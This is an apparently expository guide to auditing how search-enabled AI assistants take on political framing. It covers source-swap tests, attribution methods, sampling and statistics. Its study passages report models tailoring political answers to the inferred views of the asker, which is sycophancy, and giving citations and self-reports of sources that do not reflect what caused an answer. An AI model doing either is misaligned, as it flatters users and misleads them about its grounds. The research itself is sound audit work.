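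This seems to conflict with the small shifts that Qi and Lerman found on false claims, and with the test by NPR and NewsGuard in which chatbots did well against foreign propaganda. The type of question may explain much of the difference. Mo and colleagues asked what a treatment does "given these studies", so a model could answer correctly just by reporting what the studies found. Qi and Lerman asked models to reassess whether a claim is true. Mo and colleagues also supplied full abstracts or articles, while Qi and Lerman supplied only a few sentences. In an audit of the rent cap, asking "What do these articles say the cap would do?" will probably produce more transfer than asking "What would the cap do?", which is closer to what users ask.

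### Changing the framing but not the facts

In most of these experiments, as in the invented rent-cap articles, the two sets of documents contained different facts or arguments. Swapping whole articles therefore measures everything that an answer inherits from them, including the choice of facts. To isolate the effect of wording and emphasis, an auditor could write two versions that both contain the displaced family, the 22% increase, the shelved apartments and the fall in permits. One version would open with the family and blame landlords, and the other would open with the apartments and blame regulation. If the answers named different causes, missing facts could not explain the difference.

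*Recognizing Is Not Reversing* (2026) describes a way to produce such texts in quantity. It started with 60 English news texts of 180 to 260 words, each with a list of 6 to 10 facts. A language model rewrote each text using three framing techniques, one at a time and at three strengths, which gave 540 versions. Checks then confirmed that each version kept the facts, added no unsupported ones and used only the intended technique. However, for each text and technique, the versions are either all favorable or all unfavorable to the person or group concerned, so an auditor would have to write versions with the opposite slant to use them for a swap.

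*Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models with different headlines for the same fact, based on the framing practices of Chinese online news. The headlines biased the models' judgments of how severe an event was, but the bias was substantially smaller when the models also got the body of the article. An assistant that works mostly from titles and snippets may therefore be more susceptible to framing than one that opens the pages. An auditor who tests such an assistant by pasting complete articles into the prompt could underestimate how much framing carries over into its answers, so a swap should supply the text in the form the assistant normally receives.

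## How to trace the framing of a live answer to its cause

In a live answer, the assistant chooses what to read, whereas the auditor chooses in a document swap. A match between a live answer and its cited pages is therefore weak evidence that the pages caused the framing. A model that leans toward tenants may search for and open pages that favor them, but a model with no lean that happened to retrieve mostly such pages would leave the same record. To tell these cases apart, the auditor has to change something and see whether the answer changes too.

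### The Communist Party's website in Japan's election

Miyazaki and Hall (2026), in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, attribute a pattern in AI voting advice to a set of open web pages. In the week before Japan's Lower House election on February 8, 2026, they asked five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, with search on, which of eleven parties a voter should choose. Each prompt described an invented voter's gender and home region. Except in a control group, it also gave the voter a left-leaning or right-leaning opinion on one of 12 issues. The models received 36,300 profiles in total.

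Averaged over the 12 issues, left-leaning opinions raised the Japanese Communist Party's share of recommendations by 29 percentage points for GPT-4o Mini and by up to 60 for Grok 4.1 Fast, compared with voters who gave no opinion. Four of the five models recommended the party to fewer than 2% of voters who gave no opinion.

Agreement on policy can't explain this. Wherever the Communists take a left-leaning position, at least one other party, most often the Social Democrats, takes the same one. In a newspaper survey, the Communists were neither for nor against closer ties with China, while the Social Democrats were in favor. Yet when a voter wanted better relations with China, GPT-5 Mini's recommendations of the Communists rose by 60 points.

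Miyazaki and Hall trace the pattern to what the models could read. Major Japanese newspapers block AI crawlers, while the party's website is fully open to AI systems. The website includes the party's newspaper, Akahata, whose pages look like those of any news site. The party's site was among the domains that GPT-5 Mini and Grok cited most. In a separate test, when asked to label 30 web addresses as news media or public relations, the models often labeled some of the parties' pages as news.

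The citations support this explanation less well than they first seem to. Party websites were the main type of source in 42% of GPT-5 Mini's answers, and national newspapers in only 13%. When Grok searched only the web, newspapers were the main source in 48% of its answers. If the explanation were right, GPT-5 Mini should have favored the Communists more than Grok did, but its average effect was 53 points, compared with Grok's 60. This version of Grok cited the business daily Nikkei more than any other site, so at least some newspaper material reached it. Gemini 2.5 Flash included links in only 0.1% of its answers, too few for a comparison.

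### The same voters with search off

A retrieval-off condition tests the explanation more directly. If the models needed the party's pages to recommend it, the effect should disappear when they can't search. In a supplement to the paper, Miyazaki and Hall ran this comparison on newer and larger models on March 17, five weeks after the election. The figures show how much left-leaning opinions raised the Communists' share of recommendations:

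| Model | With search | Without search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.43 | 0.42 |

The paper labels these numbers "pp", but they are on a scale from 0 to 1, so 0.56 means 56 percentage points. A fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, refused to choose in 96 of 100 answers without search.

The effect barely changed, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's main explanation. According to the paper's own supplement, the pattern probably reflects "a structural feature of these models" rather than web search. But in a similar test of the cheaper models, with 1,100 profiles each, the effect weakened substantially without search for GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, while it held up for GPT-4o Mini and Grok 4.1 Fast. GPT-5 Mini also relied on party websites more than any other model, so the explanation has some support in its case.

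Each of the larger models answered for only 48 left-leaning voters, 48 right-leaning voters and a control group of four voters without an opinion. Chance could move the difference between the two columns by about 20 points either way, before counting the uncertainty in the control group. One changed answer among the four controls moves a result by 25 points. In another result in the supplement, the effect of right-leaning opinions on Grok 4.20's recommendations of the ruling Liberal Democrats went from −0.33 with search to +0.29 without it. Two changed control answers could account for 50 of those 62 points.

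Search also gave the models access to the election results, not just the Communists' website. Without search, GPT-5.4 and Claude had no information from after August and May 2025 respectively. The largest left-of-center party, the Centrist Reform Coalition, was only formed in January 2026. The prompt listed its name, but a model with no other information about it may have chosen a left-wing party from its training data instead. That would raise the Communists' share without search and could hide a real effect of the web pages.

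Even if a larger test confirmed the result, the party's open website could still be the cause, because companies that collect training data can usually access the same pages as search engines. The party's articles may have shaped the models months or years earlier, while the newspapers' blocks kept some of their own articles out. Or the models may recommend the Communists because many kinds of Japanese texts often mention them in debates about the pacifist constitution. Switching off search can't distinguish between these two explanations. It can only suggest that the models did not need to retrieve the party's pages during the campaign, in which case an auditor would look for the cause in training.

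Any retrieval-off comparison can also mislead the auditor. A model may rely on its documents when it has them and on its own lean when it doesn't. If both favor the same party, turning retrieval off leaves the answer unchanged, and the auditor may wrongly conclude that the model ignored the documents. To rule this out, the auditor can supply documents with the opposite slant. If the answer then changes sides, giving a transfer near 1, the documents decide the answer whenever they are present, even though the model would have given the original answer without them.

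### Grok with and without posts from X

The same study includes a cleaner comparison, in which only one kind of source changes. One version of Grok 4.1 Fast searched the web, and the other searched both the web and the social network X. Both ran during the same week and gave about 7,600 usable answers each, and their prompts differed only in the instruction on where to search. In the version that also searched X, the Communists' share of recommendations was 1.0 point lower and the Liberal Democrats' was 1.4 points lower, while the share for Reiwa, a left-wing party like the Communists, was 1.9 points higher.

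These averages are small because large changes on single issues mostly canceled out. Among voters who opposed nuclear power, adding X reduced the effect in favor of the Communists from 91 points to 67. Among voters who wanted married couples to be free to keep separate surnames, it raised the effect from 28 points to 46. With this many answers, chance can't plausibly explain differences that large, so retrieval did change what Grok recommended. The comparison of the larger models also averages over 12 issues and could hide similar changes.

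### Why removing one document can mislead

Turning search off can provide useful evidence, but an auditor who wants to know which page supplied a framing has to test documents one at a time. The obvious method is to remove one document, generate the answer again and compare the two answers. An outsider can do this by pasting the pages into a prompt. Blocking a website in a live search is a less controlled test, because the search will probably return another page in its place.

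This method fails when two documents share a framing. Suppose a model reads two articles that blame landlords for the loss of homes, T1 and T2, and a developers' article, D. The auditor runs every combination many times and counts the answers that blame landlords (the numbers are invented):

| Documents | Answers that blame landlords |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| T1 | 80% |
| T2 | 80% |
| D | 20% |
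| T1 and T2 | 80% |
| T1 and D | 50% |
| T2 and D | 50% |
| T1, T2 and D | 50% |

With all three documents, half of the answers blame landlords. Removing either of the tenants' articles, T1 or T2, leaves the figure at 50%, so neither seems to have an effect. Removing both reduces it to 20%. Each article can replace the other, so removing one at a time doesn't reveal their influence. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) describes the same problem for training data, where two copyright owners with nearly identical works could both get a score close to zero.

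The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, avoids this. The auditor considers every order in which the documents could be added one by one, and averages the change each document makes when added. Three documents can be added in six orders. T1 comes first in two of them and adds 60 points each time. In one order it follows D alone and adds 30, and in the other three it comes after T2 and adds nothing. Its value is (60 + 60 + 30 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 6 = 25 points. T2 also gets 25, and D gets −20. The values add up to 30 points, the difference between the answers with all three documents (50%) and with none (20%).

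According to *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025), the Shapley value is the only rule that meets four basic conditions, including that the values add up to the total, that documents with equal contributions get equal values, and that a document that never adds anything gets zero. But calculating it exactly for ten documents would take 20,480 answers to a single question, with 20 runs for each of the 1,024 combinations of documents. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026), which applies Shapley values to the documents behind an answer, also finds the exact calculation feasible only for small numbers of documents.

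*MaxShapley* (2025) avoids most of this work by not generating new answers. It splits the existing answer into key points, has a model score how well each source supports each point, and computes Shapley values from those scores. This may be a reasonable way to divide revenue among publishers, but because it measures agreement between a source and an answer, it would credit a tenants' article for a framing that the model would have used anyway.

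### Estimating influence from random removals

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, found a cheaper way to estimate what actually influenced an answer. Their method divides the supplied text into sources, usually sentences, and removes a random half of them, on average. It then calculates how likely the model would be to write the original statement from what is left. After repeating this with different random selections, it fits an equation of the form

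predicted score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

Here x is 1 if a source is present and 0 if it isn't, the score is a rescaled probability of the original statement, and each weight w estimates one source's influence. The fitting procedure sets most weights to zero because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. The method therefore needs few removals, and in one example 32 were enough for a text of 98 sentences. On two small open models, the method identified influential sentences at least as well as the alternatives, including removing one sentence at a time.

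The equation assumes that influences add up, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues warn that this assumption may fail when many sources contain the same information. It fails in the rent-cap example. A plain version of the equation, fitted to all eight percentages in the table, gives T1 and T2 weights of 22.5 points each and D a weight of −22.5. These weights divide the influence sensibly, but the equation also predicts that with no documents, 42.5% of answers would blame landlords, when the true figure is 20%. The researchers suggest setting aside a few removals to test the equation's predictions, which would expose the problem.

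Framing creates other difficulties for the method. If an answer opens by calling the cap a protection for families, its later sentences may follow from that opening, and the method then can't trace them to a source. Removing single sentences can also change the meaning of those around them. If the auditor removes "Builders gave their view of the cap" and keeps "It would stop construction", the builders' opinion reads as a fact.

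ContextCite also needs the probability of the original statement, which outsiders can calculate for open models but generally not for commercial assistants. For those, an auditor could use the same random removals but generate several new answers after each one and score their framing. This would take more runs, but it would measure framing directly, whereas the probability of an exact sentence also depends on its wording.

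*One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly how much repeated information matters in practice. The study used questions about long reports in which the same fact appears in several places, such as a chart and the text. For questions that four models answered correctly, the researchers covered the place that the benchmark listed as the source of the answer, and 76% to 94% of the answers stayed correct. When they covered every place they had found, only 20% to 53% did. The usual test, which covers only the listed source, would therefore have missed that the model depended on the fact for 41% to 56% of the correct answers. The rate for the newest model, GPT-6.1 Sol, was 41%. Each percentage is based on only 25 to 32 answers, and the researchers deliberately chose cases with copies, so the rates don't apply to documents in general.

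Yuan and colleagues also ran ContextCite on one of the models. When a fact had copies, the listed place received about a third of its usual score, but the scores of all the places added up to about what a single place receives when there are no copies. An auditor should therefore add up the scores of documents that share a framing, or remove all of them at once. This will often be necessary for news searches, since several websites may carry the same agency report. Removing the whole group shows whether the answer depends on the framing being in the documents, but if two articles contain it, no combination of removals can show which one the model drew on.

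### What citations and the model's own account are worth

Reading the citations, or asking the model where its answer came from, would be much easier than thousands of removals, but early generative search engines often cited pages that did not support their answers. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), human judges found that 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to, averaged over four systems that ranged from 63.6% to 89.5%. They also found that citations fully supported 58.7% of Bing Chat's statements and 67.6% of NeevaAI's. These systems are long out of date, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest.

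A citation can be correct without showing where a statement came from. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation faithful only if the cited page both supports the statement and helped cause it. A model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany can state this from memory and then cite any page that says the same.

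To test how easily this happens, they had Command R+, a model trained to answer from documents with citations, answer questions using five documents. They took a short cited phrase from each answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of another document and asked again. The model cited the altered document for that phrase in 57% of cases when the document was relevant but previously uncited, 55% when the first answer had cited it for something else, and 12% when it was a random document. The added phrase alone is not evidence for a claim, so the model seems to have chosen many of these citations by matching words.

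The paper's conclusion that up to 57% of citations are unfaithful goes further than its experiment supports, because the original document was often still available, and the model could have used it and then cited the altered one as well. The researchers also tested only one model and measured the rate on documents they had designed to attract citations. The result still matters for framing, because an assistant could describe a rent cap in its own preferred terms and then link to any pages that contain those terms.

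A model's own account of its sources raises a different problem. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) gave four open models a one-sentence document and asked them simple questions, such as the capital of France. They then asked each model whether its answer came from the document or from its own knowledge. Models credited the document when it said "The capital of France is Paris", but credited their own knowledge when they gave the same answer after reading about snow on the hills.

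The researchers then edited the models' cache, which stores the results of processing earlier text, after the models had answered but before they were asked about the answer's source. Removing or replacing the document in the cache never changed the report. But when the researchers copied in the stored results for the question and answer from a run with a different document, the report changed in every usable case, even though the visible words of the answer stayed the same. The report evidently depends on information the model stored while answering, not on rereading the document.

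This makes the report more than a guess after the fact, but an auditor still can't rely on it. Afendulev and colleagues couldn't tell whether the trace records that the model used the document or only that a supporting document was there. The model that credited the document for "Paris" would have answered "Paris" without it. Likewise, an assistant that already leans toward tenants could credit a page that agrees with it for a framing it would have used anyway. The study also covered only short factual answers, and a framing spread over several paragraphs may not leave as clear a trace.

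### Dividing the slant among the parts of the system

Instead of tracing one answer, an auditor can measure how much each part of a system contributes over many questions. Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, did this with 200 political questions that each had a liberal and a conservative answer. They combined six open models with a small retrieval program that picked one document per question, and used the formula

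system bias = s × retrieval bias + model bias + noise

Bias runs from −1 (always liberal) to +1 (always conservative). Retrieval bias is the average slant of the retrieved documents, and model bias is the slant of the model's answers without documents. The sensitivity, s, is much like transfer. It measures how much the slant of the answers changes when the slant of the documents changes by one point. To estimate it, the researchers retrained the retrieval program to produce 20 versions, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative, and kept everything else fixed. The slant of the answers changed roughly linearly with the slant of the documents.

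With the original retrieval program, whose documents had an average slant of −0.43, the results were:

| Model | Without documents | With documents |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.85 | −0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.89 | −0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | −0.81 | −0.47 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.81 | −0.52 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.14 | −0.25 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.00 | −0.02 |

The formula adds the two sources of slant, but these numbers look more like an average of them. For Llama 8B, adding liberal documents to a liberal model should have pushed the answers below −0.85. They rose to −0.50, so the "noise" term has to cover a gap of at least 0.35. Kim and colleagues include the term because they know that the model's bias doesn't carry over unchanged, but this correction is too large and regular to be noise. In these tests, giving the model a document weakened a strong lean, even when the document leaned the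 same way.

The published figures also allow a rough estimate of how far answers lean when the documents are balanced. Llama 8B's answers became neutral when the documents had an average slant of +0.40. A straight line through that point and the one in the table has a slope of about 0.6 and puts the answers at −0.24 when the documents are neutral, less than a third of the model's lean without documents. For Llama 405B, the slope is about 1 and the estimated lean with neutral documents is only −0.04. Gemma 27B, with a slope of about 0.1, hardly responded to the documents. An auditor who subtracts a model's lean with search off from its answers with search on could therefore badly misjudge what the documents contributed.

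The study measured stance in models from 2024, which had to choose between two fixed answers after reading one document. These conditions are simpler than a live search. The study's design would suit current assistants, but only a company can replace the retrieval program in its own product. Outsiders can vary the documents and switch search on and off, which gives them most of the same information if they also know what the assistant normally reads.

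### Access to what the assistant read

Logs of the pages that an assistant read but didn't cite would supply that missing information. In the Japanese study, they could show whether Grok had read the Communists' website before writing answers that linked mainly to newspapers, and whether Gemini, which almost never gave links, had read it too. The search queries would show whether the model had searched for the party by name before it saw any page. Together with the list of results, they would also show which pages the search never returned and which it returned but the model didn't read.

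With a log of the exact text the model received, an auditor could run the removal tests on that text. With only the cited pages, the auditor might remove both tenants' articles and see no change because a third, uncited article contained the same framing. The log alone can't show which page caused a framing, because a page the model received may have had no effect on the answer.

European law may now offer a route to such logs. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a Very Large Online Search Engine under the Digital Services Act (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU and is now subject to duties including risk assessments, independent audits and access to data. OpenAI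 had until the end of November to comply, according to *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Article 40 of the Act lets researchers vetted by a national regulator request non-public data to study systemic risks, including risks to elections. It is still uncertain whether OpenAI will have to hand over search queries and the text of retrieved pages, and the designation doesn't cover other companies' assistants. Researchers could make a request easier to grant by asking only for the logs of their own questions. Those logs would contain no other user's conversations, and each would match an answer the researchers already had.

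## Which questions, users and dates to sample

Even with a complete log of what the assistant read, an audit result applies only to the questions, users, language, place, product version and dates that the auditor sampled. For example, NewsGuard's 48.2% figure for partisan sites posing as local news covers only prompts based on those sites' coverage. An auditor who asks "What would the rent cap do?" a hundred times learns a lot about how the assistant answers that question, but little about how it answers a landlord who types "why rent control always fails".

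### Where the questions come from

Logged queries are closest to real use, but a log covers only the users of one service, and auditors usually filter it heavily. For *Synthetic Sources?*, Mowafak Allaham and Nicholas Diakopoulos started with Search Arena, a collection of 24,069 queries and conversations from 11,650 users of search-enabled models in spring 2025. They split the conversations into single messages, kept the English ones that sought information, and removed duplicates, which left 11,185. A program sorted these into 76 topics. Eight topics, with 1,325 queries, concerned politics or health, and dropping the queries about other countries left 432.

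The only environmental questions in Search Arena were about the weather, so the researchers took 280 questions from the log of a chatbot that answers from scientific reports on climate and biodiversity. Its users were mostly in France and asked their questions in 2023. The 712 queries are real, but they came from different groups of people. Splitting the conversations also separated follow-up questions from their context.

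An auditor can instead ask a representative sample of people what they would type, as Westwood, Grimmer and Hall did for part of their study. This includes people who don't appear in any log, although respondents may write tidier questions for a researcher than for a chatbot.

Templates repeat one sentence and change a single element, such as the name of a Senate race. This makes it easier to isolate the effect of that element, but any quirk in the sentence affects every answer. Real questions are therefore better for estimating how often assistants inherit framings, and templates are better for testing what causes it.

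### What loaded questions retrieve

Real questions often reveal what the user thinks. Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, tested how this affects six retrieval programs. They used about 17,000 news articles from AllSides, with equal numbers from the left and the right on each story. GPT-5-mini wrote 3,723 pairs of queries, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, on the same story and the same aspect of it. For the top *k* articles that a query returns,

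lean = (right-leaning articles − left-leaning articles) / k

If the right-leaning query returns five articles from the right, three from the left and two from the center, its lean is 0.2. If the matching left-leaning query returns three from the right, five from the left and two from the center, the difference is 0.4. For all six programs, the average difference was above zero, so queries tended to return articles from their own side. The researchers found the same tendency with 2,552 real questions from two political forums on Reddit.

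The paired queries differ in more than political identity. In one pair about a report on the minimum wage, the left-leaning query is about lifting nearly a million people out of poverty and the right-leaning one is about losing 500,000 jobs. Even a program insensitive to politics would return somewhat different articles for these. Tang and colleagues show that differences in vocabulary don't explain most of the gap, but differences in subject still could. This matters less for an audit of real use, because users' loaded questions also differ in subject. It is harder to know how much of the effect reaches an assistant's answer, because the assistant rewrites the question before it searches.

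The retrieval programs also ranked the doctor's matching answer lower when health questions were rewritten with features of African American Language. An auditor who writes every question in standard English can't assume the results hold for everyone.

### Who the model thinks is asking

A question with no political wording can still suggest who is asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, by Petter Törnberg and Michelle Schimmel, compares six models' answers to Pew survey questions with those of Democrats and Republicans. The main comparison uses the 500 questions on which the parties differ most:

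| Opening of the prompt | Questions on which the model was closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| "As a progressive Democrat, I want your view…" | 85–93% |
| "As a conservative Republican, I want your view…" | 14–43% |

Törnberg and Schimmel then asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear. The models named the answer typical of Democrats 75% of the time when the asker wasn't introduced, 87% when the asker was introduced as a progressive, and 19% when introduced as a conservative. When they asked the models to describe the likely asker, 94% of the 353 descriptions mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic. Introducing the asker as an academic auditor changed the share of Democratic-leaning answers by no more than five percentage points, as one would expect if the models had already assumed the asker was one.

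The paper concludes that models usually lean left partly because they are accommodating a researcher they imagine is asking. The shift when users introduce themselves as conservative is strong evidence that models adapt to the user, but this explanation of the default lean is less certain. As the paper acknowledges, a model's description of the asker may have little to do with how it chose its answer. The paper also argues that a fixed ideology can't explain why the models that started furthest left shifted the most to the right (a correlation of 0.80). But the shift is measured from the starting position, so a correlation like this can arise whenever the conservative introduction brings all the models to about the same position.

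Multiple-choice questions look like a test, and several models' output included the format as a clue that they were being tested. A question like "Will my rent go up if the cap passes?" probably looks like it came from a tenant. An auditor who wants to know what answers users get should write questions the way users do, and repeat some of them with an added sentence about who is asking.

### ChatGPT users in five states

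The Algorithms+Elections Project at Princeton tested ChatGPT through people's own accounts. Between October 31 and November 3, 2026, it recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all states with close Senate races. The participants first described their politics to the researchers, who did not pass this on to ChatGPT. Participants then installed a browser extension that used their accounts to ask ChatGPT election questions, such as "How have the tariffs affected the country?" The extension asked each question twice with memory on and twice with memory off.

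Two models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, scored the slant of each answer on a seven-point scale from −3 (most favorable to Democrats) to +3 (most favorable to Republicans). They rated a question's four answers side by side, in shuffled order, and weren't told which had used memory. The repeated answers show how much two answers differ by chance, as the identical accounts do in audits of search engines. An answer with memory and one without differed by 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points, more than two answers without memory did.

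With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's own side on average. The judges found an outright recommendation in only two of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on. One published example involves a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy. The answer scored 0 with memory off. With memory on, it scored −3, a very unusual change given the average, and recommended the Democratic candidate.

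The researchers found no substantial differences in sources or tone, so they think the slant comes from what the answers emphasize. But similar citations don't prove that ChatGPT read the same pages. The Algorithms+Elections Project also reports that answers with memory on were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often.

When Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy republished the post on November 18, the Algorithms+Elections Project still warned that these preliminary results might change. The judges may also have recognized some personalized answers, for example if one mentioned the user's job. Turning memory off doesn't make a user anonymous, because ChatGPT can often still see a name and an approximate location. The audit therefore measures only the effect of memory, and other information about the user may also change the answers.

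Political scientists chose the questions for Princeton's sample, which used real users and their histories. Allaham and Diakopoulos instead used real questions for their 712 queries, but sent them without the histories of the people who had asked them.

### Language and place

Auditors often change language and place together, for instance by comparing English questions from the United States with Spanish ones from Mexico. Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Web search in Latin America*, varied them separately. They took 1,901 news events from nine countries and put a question about each to three search engines and four models, as four types of user:

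| | Local language | English |
|---|---|---|
| In the country | Local | Tourist |
| In the United States | Diaspora | Foreigner |

For local users, 41.3% of the news outlets that search engines returned were domestic. The share was lower for every model, by between 3.6 percentage points (GPT-4o-mini) and 11.6 points (Perplexity). For the other three types of user, some models returned a higher domestic share than search engines and others a lower one, so an audit in English from an American address would have missed the consistent gap for local users.

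The researchers also measured how often a system returns to the same outlets. They calculated the chance that an outlet picked at random from one answer matches one picked from another, and took the inverse. If the chance is 1 in 100, the system has 100 "effective" outlets. All four models had fewer effective outlets than the search engines for English questions about a single country, but Grok had more than the search engines for questions in the local language.

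The events and models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer assistants may behave differently. A domestic newspaper can also adopt a foreign agency's framing, so the share of domestic outlets only roughly indicates whose framing a user gets.

In *Sources of Truth*, Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues (2026) found that the language of a question can affect whether the answer has any sources. They asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews questions about mental health, including three questions in seven languages. ChatGPT gave no sources for 33% of the answers in Twi, a language of Ghana, and 23% of those in Japanese. Questions in Spanish often led to Spanish pages on US government sites. Everyone who collected the answers was in the United States, so their location may explain some of these results.

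### The product, its developer interface and the date

Most audits use the developer interface, or API, because it is easy to automate. Nguyen and colleagues ran their questions through both the API and the consumer products, and found that the difference between them depends on the company. Perplexity's product and its API model cited almost the same mix of sources. ChatGPT cited 641 different websites in English, while GPT-5.4-mini, the API model they used to represent it, cited 21. GPT-5.4-mini searched the web for only 19% of the English questions as originally worded, but for 99% when the questions ended with a request to list sources. OpenAI doesn't disclose which model its free product uses, so part of the gap may come from comparing different models.

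*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) compared a product and an API that matched more closely, because ChatGPT's default model for logged-out users, GPT-5.3 Instant, was also available through the API. The study used 401 questions from tests of social bias and safety. With search on, the product and the API often cited different sources for the same question, even when they chose the same answer. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of product recommendations, also found that the websites and the mix of sources differed between product and API.

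Some of the difference between APIs and chatbot interfaces remains without search. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) compared seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on nine tests. They disabled search or, for Gemini, instructed the system not to use it. Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the APIs. Changing the API's settings or adding publicly circulated versions of the products' hidden instructions did not reliably close the gap.

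None of these comparisons measured political framing, and results from the API and the consumer apps won't always differ. In Convovo's test of voting advice, the apps' picks largely matched the API's. But an auditor can't know in advance whether the two will match, and *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) notes that direct comparisons are still few. The auditor therefore can't assume that API results describe the product without checking a sample of the questions there.

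The date matters because companies update models and the web changes. Many updates are unannounced, so even a model with a fixed name is what *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) calls "a moving target". MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI* describes a study that queried 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024, collecting over 16 million election-related responses to more than 12,000 prompts. Kulp (2025), in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*, reports that the traits the models associated with each candidate shifted over that period.

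With search on, an assistant's answers can change overnight even if the model doesn't. An auditor comparing search on with search off should therefore ask each question in both conditions at nearly the same time. Wang and colleagues waited until every session was ready, then submitted the question in all of them within seconds. If one condition ran in October and the other in November, a month of campaign news could look like an effect of retrieval.

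### Missing answers and missing pages

Some of the planned data will be missing, and the gaps are rarely random. Google shows AI Overviews for only some searches. If it withholds them on the most contested questions, an audit of the rest will make Google's summaries look milder than a full set would. Refusals cause the same problem. If a model declines to answer more often with search off, the average with search on will include questions missing from the average with search off. The auditor should compare the two conditions on the questions answered in both, and report separately how many went unanswered in each.

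Some answers have no links. In the Japanese election study, Gemini 2.5 Flash almost never showed any, though it had search available. Among the 2,848 answers in Allaham and Diakopoulos's audit, the share without citations was 11.6% for health, 8.2% for the environment and 5.7% for politics. Kerche and colleagues could see all the pages that some systems retrieved but only the pages that GPT cited, so they compared GPT's citations with the other systems' full retrieval lists.

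The rules for collecting data can also affect the gaps. Nguyen and colleagues report that 7.3% of the products' answers and 19.8% of the API's had no citations. But their instructions said to repeat a question to the products up to five times if no sources appeared, while they never repeated an API request for that reason. This could explain part of the difference.

Auditors lose more data when they try to download the cited pages. Allaham and Diakopoulos, who wanted to know how many of the pages were AI-generated, got the text of 19,154 of the 26,266 different pages the four systems had cited, or 72.9%. The rest were what appeared to be videos, images or other non-text material (16.2% of all the pages), PDF files (about 4%), and pages that were inaccessible or gone (about 7%).

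A detection program, Pangram, classified 3,056 of the downloaded pages, or 16%, as AI-generated. Another 7,112 cited pages are missing, so the share of all cited pages could be anywhere from 11.6% (3,056 / 26,266), if none of the missing pages were AI-generated, to 38.7% ((3,056 + 7,112) / 26,266), if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely, but the 16% is weak evidence about the missing pages. The paper's figures by topic, such as 16.3% for health, are shares of all cited pages, so they count every missing page as human-written.

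The detector made no mistakes on 200 texts by people but missed 31% of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as AI-generated, so the true share of AI-generated pages among those downloaded is probably above 16%. The detected share ranged from 7.3% for ChatGPT to 27.8% for Copilot. A framing that an assistant takes from an AI-generated page may have started as the lean of the model that wrote the page.

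When sources are missing from the auditor's data, the audit overstates how much of the framing comes from the model. Suppose an assistant takes its account of the rent cap from a YouTube video that the auditor can't analyze. The framing will appear in the answer but in none of the downloaded pages, so the auditor may attribute it to the model. Transcribing a random sample of the missing videos would show how often this happens.

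### Why 3,150 answers can count as 69

Answers to the same question resemble each other, so counting answers overstates how much data an audit has. In Miyazaki and Thompson's Senate study, each model gave 3,150 answers, about 90 on each of the 35 races, but the ninetieth answer about Ohio adds little to the first 89.

Statisticians describe this with a correlation, ρ. It is 0 if two answers to the same question are no more alike than answers to different questions, and 1 if all answers to a question are identical. If each question has *m* answers,

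effective number of answers = total number of answers / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If ρ is 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 89 × 0.5 = 45.5, so the 3,150 answers carry as much information as about 69 answers to different questions (3,150 / 45.5). For a share near 50%, the margin of error is then about 12 percentage points. An auditor who treated all the answers as independent would report a margin of less than 2 points.

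| Questions | Runs of each | Total answers | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 1 | 35 | 35 |
| 35 | 5 | 175 | 58 |
| 35 | 90 | 3,150 | 69 |
| 315 | 10 | 3,150 | 573 |
| 1,050 | 3 | 3,150 | 1,575 |

With an intraclass correlation of 0.5 between answers to the same question, the effective sample size for 35 questions cannot exceed 35 / 0.5 = 70, however many times each question is run. Spreading 3,150 answers over 1,050 questions instead of 35 makes the effective sample size more than 20 times as large.

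This applies when the questions are a sample from a larger set. The 35 races were all the Senate races of 2026, so extra runs do improve precision for a claim about those races alone. Extra runs can't show what would have happened with a different wording.

Each question needs a few runs, because a single answer can't show how much the system's answers vary. In Encarnación and colleagues' tests, up to 21% of the questions got inconsistent answers over three runs. Each run also needs its own session. AI Snake Oil's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* criticized an early audit for putting dozens of questions into one prompt, where earlier answers can influence later ones.

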